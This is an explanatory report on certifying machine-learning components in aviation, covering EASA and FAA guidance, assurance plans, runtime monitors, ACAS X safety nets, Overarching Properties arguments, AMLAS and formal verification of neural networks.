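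The FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*. Their leaders will review progress regularly, but the commitments Ryan lists don't include a date for accepting ED-324. If the FAA's delay in recognising ARP4754B is any guide, companies could wait well beyond ED-324's publication for both regulators to accept it.

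## What can a developer put in an assurance plan while the standard is a draft?

A developer seeking approval before ED-324 is published has to propose its own evidence and persuade the regulator to accept it. The developer can still write a PSAC for the conventional software. For the learned part, EASA asks in Issue 02 for a "plan for learning aspects of certification", in which the developer describes its learning process and how it will meet each objective.

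The requirements behind this plan cover accuracy, information security, interfaces, monitoring of the operating domain, detection of unfamiliar inputs and recording of data in service. EASA also wants performance metrics that let the safety team estimate how likely the model is to fail in each relevant way.

Developers can make the plan easier to defend by keeping the function advisory, narrowing its operating domain, surrounding the network with conventional software, or checking all the network's outputs before flight. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a review of 329 publications on AI safety. The review found several such approaches but no unified framework for showing that a system is safe enough.

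### Keep the function advisory

A function that only advises the pilot can often be assigned level D, as Collins's cruise-level network is. This depends on pilots checking the advice, so EASA wants tests to verify that users can oversee the system.

Even at level D, a developer needs evidence about the data and the model. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) turns this evidence into a score. Reviewers and automated checks score each activity out of 100, and the weights depend on the assurance level, the AI Level and the complexity of the model. The test case, Air Sight, uses the object-detection network YOLOv8 to identify military and civilian vehicles for the crew of a surveillance aircraft.

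| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| **Total** | | | **74.7** |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "moderate assurance", and Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D. No regulator has endorsed that conclusion, and an average is a poor way to reach it. With no quality assurance, Air Sight would still score 64.2, above the threshold of 60 for "insufficient assurance". Under DO-178C, a developer can't make up for a missed objective with a good result elsewhere.

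The team also added random noise to the test images. The network then found 75% of the objects, which the team considered a minimal loss of performance. The mission determines whether a crew can work with a detector that misses a quarter of the vehicles.

The automated checks are more useful because a developer can repeat them with little effort after each retraining. The study also lists events that should trigger recertification, including a drop in accuracy, a new type of mission, and a change of more than 30% in the data. A developer could include such triggers in its plan but would have to justify the 30% threshold.

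### Narrow the operating domain

A runway detector that works only in daylight needs no night images, and its developer has fewer combinations of conditions to test. The developer still has to describe the domain completely.

EASA separates the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the more detailed ODD of the learned constituent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by the developers of the German Aerospace Center's method, derives one from the other for pyCASX, an experimental system whose networks advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

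They first specified that pilots would use the system as a last resort, in controlled airspace, with both aircraft broadcasting their positions. They then listed the relevant conditions under scenery, environment and moving objects, and marked each one as included or excluded. Next they divided the system into functions. Conventional software detects other aircraft and displays the advice, while the neural networks only choose the advice. One group of networks handles climbs and descents, and another handles turns.

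For the vertical networks, the developers considered whether each condition sets a physical range or changes how aircraft behave. They dropped terrain because a separate system warns about it. They replaced altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, which is what matters for these networks. The limits on speed and time determine the range of this difference. For example, if two aircraft move vertically toward each other at 100 feet per second each, they can be 8,000 feet apart 40 seconds before they meet.

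The developers then considered the effects of the sensors and the pilot, and added GPS error and pilot response time. They ended with 16 attributes for each group of networks, while the MLEAP project had listed only six for the horizontal case. The MLEAP list left out aircraft type, so helicopter data could have entered a dataset meant for aeroplanes.

The method is better at finding conditions than at setting their values. The developers assumed that GPS error and pilot delay are zero. But a pilot who starts a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb five seconds late will be 125 feet lower than a pilot who starts on time, so a regulator would probably want a realistic range for the delay. The developers also left most of the data distributions blank because they had not yet collected the data. By their own count, they fully met 72.2% of the EASA requirements they considered and partly met the rest.

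A narrow domain helps only if the system can detect inputs from outside that domain. EASA expects the developer to provide this detection and a safe response. Detection is fairly simple for a number such as an altitude difference, but much harder for an image. EASA suggests a discriminator that recognises unfamiliar images. This is often another network, like the autoencoder in ADIMA, so the developer may have a second learned model to assure.

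### Surround the network with conventional software

ASTM F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex to assure in the usual way. The architecture works as follows:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data and passes it on.
2. The complex function, in this case a neural network, proposes an action.
3. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
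4. If it is, a switch disconnects the network and gives control to a recovery function, which does something simple and safe.

The developer uses conventional methods to assure everything except the network. The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose a network steers a drone that must stay inside a boundary. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. If switching from the network to the recovery takes half a second, the drone travels another 10 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 60 metres from the boundary, whatever the network outputs.

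This works well because distance to a boundary is easy to measure and stopping is safe for many drones. An airliner can't stop in the air, so its recovery function has to keep it flying.

*Dissimilar redundancy* uses a second channel that performs the same function in a different way. A comparator checks whether the two agree. If they disagree, the comparator can't identify which is wrong, so it has to remove the output or use a fallback. With three channels, the system can follow the majority.

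The benefit depends on how often the channels fail together. Suppose a network shows a runway in the wrong place on one approach in 1,000, and the second channel misses one such error in 100. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one approach in 100,000. But if a tenth of the network's errors come from glare on a camera that both channels use, the rate is

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

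or about one approach in 9,000. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to have this problem, because both lack the same examples. A conventional algorithm with a different sensor is a better second channel.

### Can a monitor be simpler than the function it checks?

A monitor is useful only if recognising a bad answer is easier than producing a good one. This is true for the cruise-level function, because a few lines of code can compare the recommended altitude with the aircraft's limit. A runway detector is harder to monitor, because a program that could always tell whether the outline was in the right place would have to locate the runway itself.

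A monitor that compares the detector's output with the runway's position in a database is simple enough for conventional software, but it needs GPS to locate the aircraft. If the camera is meant to help pilots when GPS fails, the monitor stops working when they need the detector. The developer must then either switch the detector off whenever GPS is unavailable, and lose most of its value, or find much stronger evidence about the network.

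False alarms are another drawback. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of misplaced outlines but also removes 1% of correct ones. In 100,000 approaches, the network misplaces the outline 100 times, and the monitor catches 98 of those errors. It also removes 999 correct outlines, so about 91% of its removals are unnecessary.

For an advisory display, this mainly reduces availability. If the monitor ordered the aircraft to abandon its landing, the same rate would cause 999 unnecessary manoeuvres, each with some risk. Frequent false alarms also add to the pilots' workload, a problem that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the current airborne collision-avoidance system. Loosening the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors through, so a plan needs targets for both false alarms and missed errors.

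### Check every answer before flight

A developer can avoid most questions about generalisation by checking every answer the system can give. The simplest way is to use the network only on the ground, to fill in a table of answers. The aircraft then carries only the table, which engineers have checked and can treat as conventional data.

A computer on the ground can check billions of entries in hours, but the aircraft may not have room to store them.

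The designers of ACAS X, the planned successor to today's collision-avoidance system, calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. A reduced version still needs at least four, but a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

A *safety net* combines a network with a table of the network's mistakes. Christensen and colleagues built theirs as follows:

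1. They divided each input into fixed values, which gave a finite grid of situations, and took the correct advice for each from the original table.
2. They trained the networks on every point in the grid. Overfitting doesn't matter here, because there are no other points.
3. They ran the finished networks on every point and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong.
4. In use, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point and looks there for a stored correction. If it finds none, it uses the network's answer.

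The team tried 120 designs, varying the number of layers, their width, the activation function and how the answers were encoded, and trained each network five times. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. The choice of design affects only the size of the system, because a worse network needs a longer list of corrections.

The final systems are simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical parts of ACAS X. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each about a million bytes.

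| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit in current avionics and match the original advice at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several EASA objectives outright. For LM-04, the generalisation gap is zero because every grid point has been tested. The same check verifies the model against its full specification. For this kind of problem, an exhaustive check is much stronger evidence than a statistical bound.

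The guarantee doesn't cover the spaces between the grid points. The horizontal grid has a bearing every nine degrees, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's position by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 700 feet at a range of 9,000 feet. The original tables reduce this error by interpolating between points. An earlier safety-net study proved agreement across whole regions instead of single points, but only for a small part of the problem.

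The simplified systems also don't need a network. A plain table with one byte per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. The team estimates that better storage would reduce the vertical safety net to 20 MiB, but a plain table with half a byte per point would take about 17 MiB. The argument for a network therefore depends on the full ACAS X, which has about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in the simplified horizontal system. Nobody yet knows how large a safety net for the full system would be.

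The approach also requires a correct answer for every possible input, so it doesn't work for camera images. Because wrong collision-avoidance advice can be catastrophic, EASA's limit on assurance levels could exclude even a safety net that is correct at every point.

### When can a monitor lower the network's assurance level?

Aviation's system-level standards already let developers assign lower levels to parts that back each other up. Under ARP4754A, the parts must be independent in two ways. They need different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement can't affect both, and separate development, so that they are unlikely to contain the same error. The developer can then choose between two options:

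| Severity of the failure | One part alone | Two independent parts, first option | Two independent parts, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the other at C or higher | Both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the other at D or higher | Both at C |

For a hazardous function, a developer might propose a conventional monitor at level B and a network at level D. EASA excludes learned items at levels A and B, so lowering the network's level could determine whether EASA considers it at all.

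Bezzecchi and colleagues understand EASA to rule out lowering a learned component's assurance level "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". EASA's own wording is narrower: "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". EASA tells developers to assign levels down to the constituent using ARP4754B, with adaptations, and allows different constituents in one system to have different levels.

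On the narrower reading, the network gets no reduction if the developer treats the monitor as part of the constituent's output processing, but the usual rules on independence could apply if the monitor is a separate conventional item outside the constituent. The narrower reading fits the text better, but a developer should get EASA's agreement before designing a product around it. EASA could also change the wording when it finalises Issue 03. The FAA gave Collins's network no reduction for being a small part of a larger program, but that case didn't test an independent monitor.

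There is a good argument for allowing the reduction. If a monitor reliably blocks every dangerous output, it doesn't matter whether the error came from a bad weight or a programming mistake. Refusing any credit would also discourage developers from adding protection.

The argument against a reduction is that the monitor may have to act too often. The independence rules assume that errors left in either part are rare, but a network that is wrong on one approach in 1,000 relies on its monitor routinely, so a flaw in the monitor is much more likely to cause harm. A reduction is easiest to justify when the monitor measures the danger directly with its own sensor and always has a safe fallback, as in the drone example, and hard to justify for a camera system whose monitor uses the same images.

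### An illustration: a plan for a level C runway detector

In an invented example, a detector outlines the runway on the pilot's display in daylight. The safety team classes a misplaced outline that goes unnoticed as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A conventional monitor compares the outline with a database and GPS, and removes the outline if they disagree. The developer assigns level C to both the detector and the monitor and claims no reduction in level, which avoids the dispute over EASA's wording.

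If the aircraft makes one approach every two hours, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. A network that misplaces the outline on one approach in 1,000 meets this limit only if the monitor catches at least 98% of the errors. The developer could show this with 95% confidence by testing the monitor on 149 independent misplaced outlines, provided it catches them all, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. Waiting for 149 natural errors would take about 149,000 approaches, so the developer would have to create most of the errors artificially and argue that they resemble real ones.

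Researchers have built a runway sign classifier that fits existing development processes at level C, according to Christensen and colleagues, but that doesn't make its methods an accepted means of compliance. The developer should therefore discuss the items marked "No" with the regulator before paying for thousands of labelled images.

| Planned evidence | What the developer would provide | Does an accepted method exist? |
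|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Failure conditions, probability limits and assurance levels | Yes, in the existing system standards |
| Operating domain | Ranges for light, visibility, runway type, distance, approach angle and lens dirt, reviewed by experts | No, only draft guidance and research methods |
| Data requirements | Minimum number of images for each condition, and a second check of every label | No |
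| Performance on new images | At most 1.8% of runways missed in 10,000 independent images, which supports a claim of 3% | Partly; the statistics are standard but there is no pass mark |
| Replacement for low-level requirements and structural coverage | Data requirements, coverage of the operating domain and tests with disturbed images | No |
| Conversion for the aircraft | The same images run through the trained and installed versions, with a limit on the difference | Partly; the comparison is routine but the standard for it is a draft |
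| Software and hardware that run the model | A PSAC, and evidence under DO-178C and DO-254 | Yes |
| Runtime monitor | Tests on 149 misplaced outlines, and correct outlines removed on at most 1% of approaches | Partly; DO-178C covers the code but not how many errors it must catch |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | Limits on brightness and blur, and a discriminator tested on images from outside the domain | No |
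| Use by pilots | Simulator trials in which pilots have to notice a misplaced outline | Partly; existing rules cover the display but not reliance on a learned model |
| Changes and service data | Version control for images and weights, recorded errors, and triggers for reassessment | Partly; DO-178C covers version control of the software but not the triggers |

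## Can a structured safety argument replace the missing standard?

Regulators accept no method for several items in the runway detector's plan. Instead of waiting for a standard, the developer could argue directly that the product is safe and offer that argument, with its evidence, as the means of compliance. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) suggests assurance cases for this purpose, citing the computer scientist John Rushby, who argues that less prescriptive methods of this kind have helped industries reduce accidents and deaths significantly.

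Aviation's main framework for structured safety arguments is the *Overarching Properties*, three short statements about a finished product. They came out of an FAA workshop in December 2015, and a working group of industry and government engineers finalized the current text in 2019.

### Three properties instead of a checklist

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA guide, explains the three statements. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

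- **Intent.** The defined intended behaviour is a correct and complete record of the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness.** Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- **Innocuity.** If the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

"Desired behaviour" means everything the stakeholders need, including what the regulations and the safety assessment require. The "defined intended behaviour" is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. "Foreseeable" conditions include all known abnormal ones. An impact is "unacceptable" if it compromises the safety assessment.

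The faulty stall-warning network from earlier, which gives no warning at 25 degrees and above, shows how the properties differ. If the requirement is to warn at every angle above 15 degrees, the network lacks Correctness. If the requirement covers angles only up to 23 degrees, as the training examples did, the network meets it. The fault is then in Intent, because pilots still need a warning at 26 degrees. Innocuity concerns behaviour that nobody asked for. If the network also shook the control column during taxiing, the developer would have to show that this did no harm.

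Holloway separates whether a product has the three properties from whether they are enough to justify approval. He assumes they are enough but acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown this. The framework also lets developers assume, without having to justify it, that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a stall warning but doubtful for runway recognition, which nobody can specify completely.

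Developers who use the properties still need a safety assessment, assurance levels, version control and a defined plan. Holloway also warns that an applicant who leaves the evidence until the end of development will almost certainly finish later and pay more.

The working group originally wanted a checklist too. It spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies by RESSAC, a European research project, exposed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments.

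### How to build an argument

*An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) defines an argument as an attempt to convince someone of a conclusion by reasoning from premises. An assurance case is larger and may also include test results, design documents and other material. The paper presents the argument as an aid to negotiation between applicant and regulator. It treats the Overarching Properties as a statement of the purpose of standards such as DO-178C, not as a replacement for them.

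The NASA notation for these arguments has three parts: a claim, a reason for believing it, and the premises behind the reason. In an invented example, the developer of the runway detector might write:

- **Claim:** the detector misses no more than 3% of runways in its operating domain.
- **Reason:** Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error rate, given enough independent test images.
- **Premise 1:** the detector missed at most 1.8% of 10,000 test images.
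- **Premise 2:** nobody used the test images to develop the detector.
- **Premise 3:** the test images are independent and represent the approaches the aircraft will fly.

A test report can support the first premise, and version-control records can support the second. The third is too broad for one document to support, so the developer must split it into smaller premises about weather, runway types and camera condition until evidence can support each one. The developer must also state any assumptions that someone else will check, for example that the camera always prepares images the same way.

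### A runway-alignment system at level A

In July 2026, GE engineers working under an FAA contract published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the most demanding test of this approach so far. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown and might serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The team assigned it level A to test the argument as rigorously as possible.

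The aircraft has cameras on its nose, left wing and right wing. Each feeds a separate perception subsystem, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team considered one version that a pilot can override and another with no human supervision.

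For the network, the team used a public Stanford dataset of flight simulator images, with 179,327 for training and 26,396 for testing. The dataset's creators had reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels so that a formal verification tool could analyse the network. They trained one network for each of the four lighting conditions and a fifth on all the images. The table gives each network's test error, where lower is better.

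| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The team chose the network trained on all conditions. Its error at night is lower than the night-only network's, but still four to six times its error in other conditions. This score combines squared errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how far from the centreline the aircraft might end up.

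The data also cover much less than the design does. Every image comes from a camera on the right wing of one simulated light aircraft on one simulated runway, so the results provide no evidence about the nose and left-wing cameras, other runways or real images.

### From hazards to requirements

The safety team traced two kinds of failure, lost data and wrong data, from the network up to the whole system.

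| Level | Lost data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Network and filter | The image is unlike the training data, so the filter rejects it | Noise, tilt or stretching in the image makes the network give a wrong answer |
| Perception subsystems | All three stop providing estimates | The combined estimates are dangerously misleading |
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |

The team classified both kinds of failure as catastrophic, so the developer can't make the system safe just by setting the filter to reject every doubtful image.

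The engineers then wrote four example requirements. Two require the subsystem, and the network within it, to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway. The third requires the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. The last requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

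The training-data requirement is the most useful idea because it links the data to a specific hazard, but the team calls it "notional" and did not assess its quality. None of the four requirements sets a limit on error, so a network that was always ten degrees off could satisfy them.

The disagreement alarm also needs more work. If ten cycles took one second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and pointing three degrees off course would drift about three metres before the alarm. In the version without human supervision, the alarm is useful only if another system responds to it.

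### The three arguments

The GE team adapted its arguments from a set it had written for a level D battery monitor. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, describe that earlier work. In the 2026 version, the main premises are as follows:

- **Intent:** the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and nobody uses the network outside its intended scope.
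- **Correctness:** the developers trained the network properly. A separate set of test data represents the operating conditions, and both the trained network and the installed version meet the requirements on those data.
- **Innocuity:** the safety assessment identifies every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and a requirement prevents or limits each one.

Engineers can't identify surplus weights as they can surplus code, so the team argues from the network's behaviour instead. If the assessment has found every dangerous behaviour and the requirements deal with them all, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact, whatever its weights are for. Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc" solution in 2023.

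The logic is valid, but the whole difficulty is showing that the assessment has found every failure condition. The 2026 team acknowledges that this is hard to prove in a real-world environment, and describes its own list as representative, not exhaustive.

### What changed between level D and level A?

The earlier system used neural networks to estimate the charge and health of a flight recorder's backup battery, where a failure would have only minor effects. For the runway system, the team had to strengthen the arguments in several places.

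| Issue | Battery monitor, level D | Runway alignment, level A |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or incorrect training examples | No premise, because level D does not require a review of low-level requirements | The Intent argument has to exclude them |
| Training process | No premise about using the intended data | The Correctness argument sets conditions on training |
| Dangerous behaviour | Requirements on the component must deal with it | Requirements on the component or on equipment that receives its output must deal with it |
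| Data preparation | No explicit assumption | Preparation must be identical in development, testing and service |

The third change matters most. A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, and it has no other information that could reveal the mistake. Engineers expect this of a statistical model and would not normally call it a failure. At level A, the team counted it as one whenever it could contribute to a failure of the whole system. No requirement on the network could rule out such errors, so the team added the two extra cameras and made the flight management system responsible for catching them.

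This redundancy is sensible, but its benefit depends on how often the networks fail together. Suppose each network gives a dangerously wrong answer on one landing in 10,000, and each flight lasts an hour. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three networks are wrong together about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸, times per hour, which is 30 times the level A limit. If 1% of each network's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as darkness or worn paint, the rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 times the limit.

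Even the level D argument was hard to complete. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway report that the data, which came from laboratory tests of four batteries, did not represent real use well enough to fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness for the network that estimates battery health. They also report that Innocuity was established. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which Innocuity follows only if the component also has Correctness.

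### What does the GE team consider unproven?

The team did not provide a complete body of evidence for its level A arguments, and it lists problems that others would have to solve first. Engineers need a way to define an "unusual" image precisely enough to build the filter, an efficient test of whether a dataset is representative, and reliable methods of detecting a network's errors during operation. The team also asks whether the arguments should require some explanation of how the network works.

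Another open problem is how to assign a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. This is the most serious open problem for level A because, without that probability, a safety engineer can't show that the system meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The structured argument can include the probability but doesn't provide a way to obtain it.

### York's stage-by-stage alternative

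The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, which follow the order in which developers build a model. At each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence they have just produced, and they return to an earlier stage if a requirement does not hold. The original method covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

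| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and give the learned component its safety requirements | No change |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into terms that model developers can use, such as acceptable rates of missed detections | Judge sequences of actions, so the requirements overlap with those of the whole system |
| 3. Data | Justify the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then produce datasets | Apply the same four tests to the simulator, then write plans for training, testing and verification |
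| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally | Also design the reward that guides learning |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against its safety requirements | Follow a verification plan that an independent team wrote |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model within the system and log erroneous behaviour | Do the same with the trained agent |

Stage 3 changes most because a reinforcement learner creates its own data by acting. If the simulator's brakes work better than real ones, the agent will learn the wrong stopping distances, even though nobody has mislabelled any data. Imrie and colleagues also advise developers to treat the reward as a sign of whether the agent is learning, not as proof that it behaves safely. An agent could earn a high total reward by reaching its goal quickly, even if it occasionally collides with something.

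They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before its energy runs out. It must succeed on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that the chance of a collision must not exceed 10%, but it could also mean a 10% chance of avoiding one. A developer could collect strong evidence for the wrong reading, the kind of mistake Intent is supposed to expose.

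AMLAS gives developers more practical direction than the Overarching Properties because it specifies what to produce and when. However, developers using AMLAS assume at stage 1 that the requirements they receive are correct and leave the evidence for that to the wider safety case, whereas an Intent argument under the Overarching Properties has to provide it. The two methods are compatible, since the output of an AMLAS stage could support a premise about data or testing in an Overarching Properties argument.

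Developers can also apply the three properties directly to reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) outlines an argument for each property and adds a runtime switch that can take control away from the learned component.

### Are structured arguments reliable?

A team writing a safety argument chooses the conclusion before gathering the evidence, which makes confirmation bias more likely. A team that collected images in four lighting conditions will naturally look for proof that the network works in those four, and may never consider fog. Defenders of safety arguments recommend also writing down *defeaters*, specific reasons why a premise might be false or might not support the conclusion. "The test set has no images of wet runways" is a defeater for Premise 3 in the earlier example.

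Some evidence suggests that this helps. Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, their lamp-detection system. Many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they concern human users, but the properties helped the team find several defeaters in its own technology. Daw and Holloway report that these included problems with the operating domain and test coverage that other approaches had left implicit. Daw also worked on ADIMA, so the evidence would be stronger if assessors with no stake in the method found similar gaps.

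A broad premise such as "the test data represent the operating conditions" can hide weak evidence because it combines hundreds of facts. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance without refinement. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) adds that they are harder to enforce without a clear checklist and reports little sign of wide adoption at that time.

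Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the same properties fit many technologies. They cite 14 case studies, five of them on systems that use AI. The studies show that engineers can write such arguments for realistic products, but not that two assessors would reach the same verdict on a given argument, which a regulator would need to know.

Assessors could state how confident they are in each premise. The 2023 battery argument has 11 premises in its full form. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 11 are true is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each premise. This helps find the weakest premise, but the numbers are opinions, and 99.5% confidence in a dataset doesn't show whether the network fails once in a billion hours.

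Safety arguments are also harder to review. A DO-178C reviewer has a list of 71 objectives to check at level A, but a reviewer of an argument also has to decide whether a premise is missing. Wasson and Holloway name training as one of the obstacles to wider use, and the FAA (2022) planned training material for certification engineers as part of its research on less prescriptive methods. Independent review helps only if the reviewers understand both machine learning and the aircraft, and few people understand both.

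Wasson and Holloway point out that aviation has always relied on arguments, mostly unwritten ones. Decades of service with conventional software support the unwritten argument behind DO-178C. Learned components have no comparable record, and writing the argument down shows that this evidence is missing but does not provide it.

For now, a structured safety argument works best as a way of organising evidence from other methods. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe an underwater inspection vehicle whose developers used a structured argument to break down its mission and formally verified the networks that interpret its sonar. Even so, they conclude that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

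### Has a regulator accepted one?

There is no clear sign that any aviation regulator has accepted a structured argument as the main evidence for a learned function at level A or B. According to the GE team, in July 2026 the FAA and NASA were still considering the Overarching Properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance. The team's report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft industry standard exclude learned items at levels A and B, and Collins's agreement with the FAA covers only level D.

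Other industries give safety cases a more formal role, and UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around one. In aviation, a developer could already propose an Overarching Properties argument in an issue paper. The argument is most likely to succeed at level D, where Paul and colleagues could match most of their premises to reviews and tests that DO-178C already requires. At level C, a developer could use it to argue for a substitute for low-level requirements and structural coverage, but the FAA or EASA would still have to agree that the substitute was good enough.

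## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

To verify a neural network formally, a developer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs Y, and a program called a *verifier* tries to show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where f is the network. For the faulty stall-warning network from earlier, X could be all angles from 15.1 to 40 degrees and Y all outputs greater than 1. A verifier would refute this claim with a *counterexample*, such as 26 degrees, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

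A verifier can also run out of time or return "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Incompleteness slows the developer down, but unsoundness is dangerous because it can produce a "proof" that an unsafe network is safe.

### Why the problem splits into cases

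Each ReLU unit, max(0, z), is either off or on. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the whole network to one linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value. Verification is difficult because n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, a problem that structural coverage shares.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. They showed how to encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

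Exact solvers try to avoid most of the combinations. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. It searches for a counterexample as follows:

1. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits, and temporarily ignores the rule that each unit's output must equal max(0, z).
2. It picks a unit that breaks this rule, corrects the unit's input or output, and repairs any equation or limit that the correction upsets.
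3. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is off and another where it is on.
4. If it finds values that satisfy everything, it has a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The solver also narrows the possible range of each value as it works. If the narrowed range shows that a unit's z can't be negative, the unit is always on and the solver doesn't need to split it. Katz and colleagues found that the solver often had to split only about 10% of the units.

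### How bound propagation works

*Bound propagation* skips the search. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every possible output. This range is an *over-approximation* because it is usually wider than the network's actual range of outputs. If the whole range is safe, the property holds. If part of it is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the network might produce those outputs or the estimate might be too loose.

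The following invented network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, 1 + x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y is a steering command in degrees that must never exceed 2.2.

**Simple ranges.** The expression 1 + x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two maximums gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the limit because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₂. The network can't reach 3, since h₁ is 2 only when x₂ is 0 and h₂ is 1 only when x₂ is 1.

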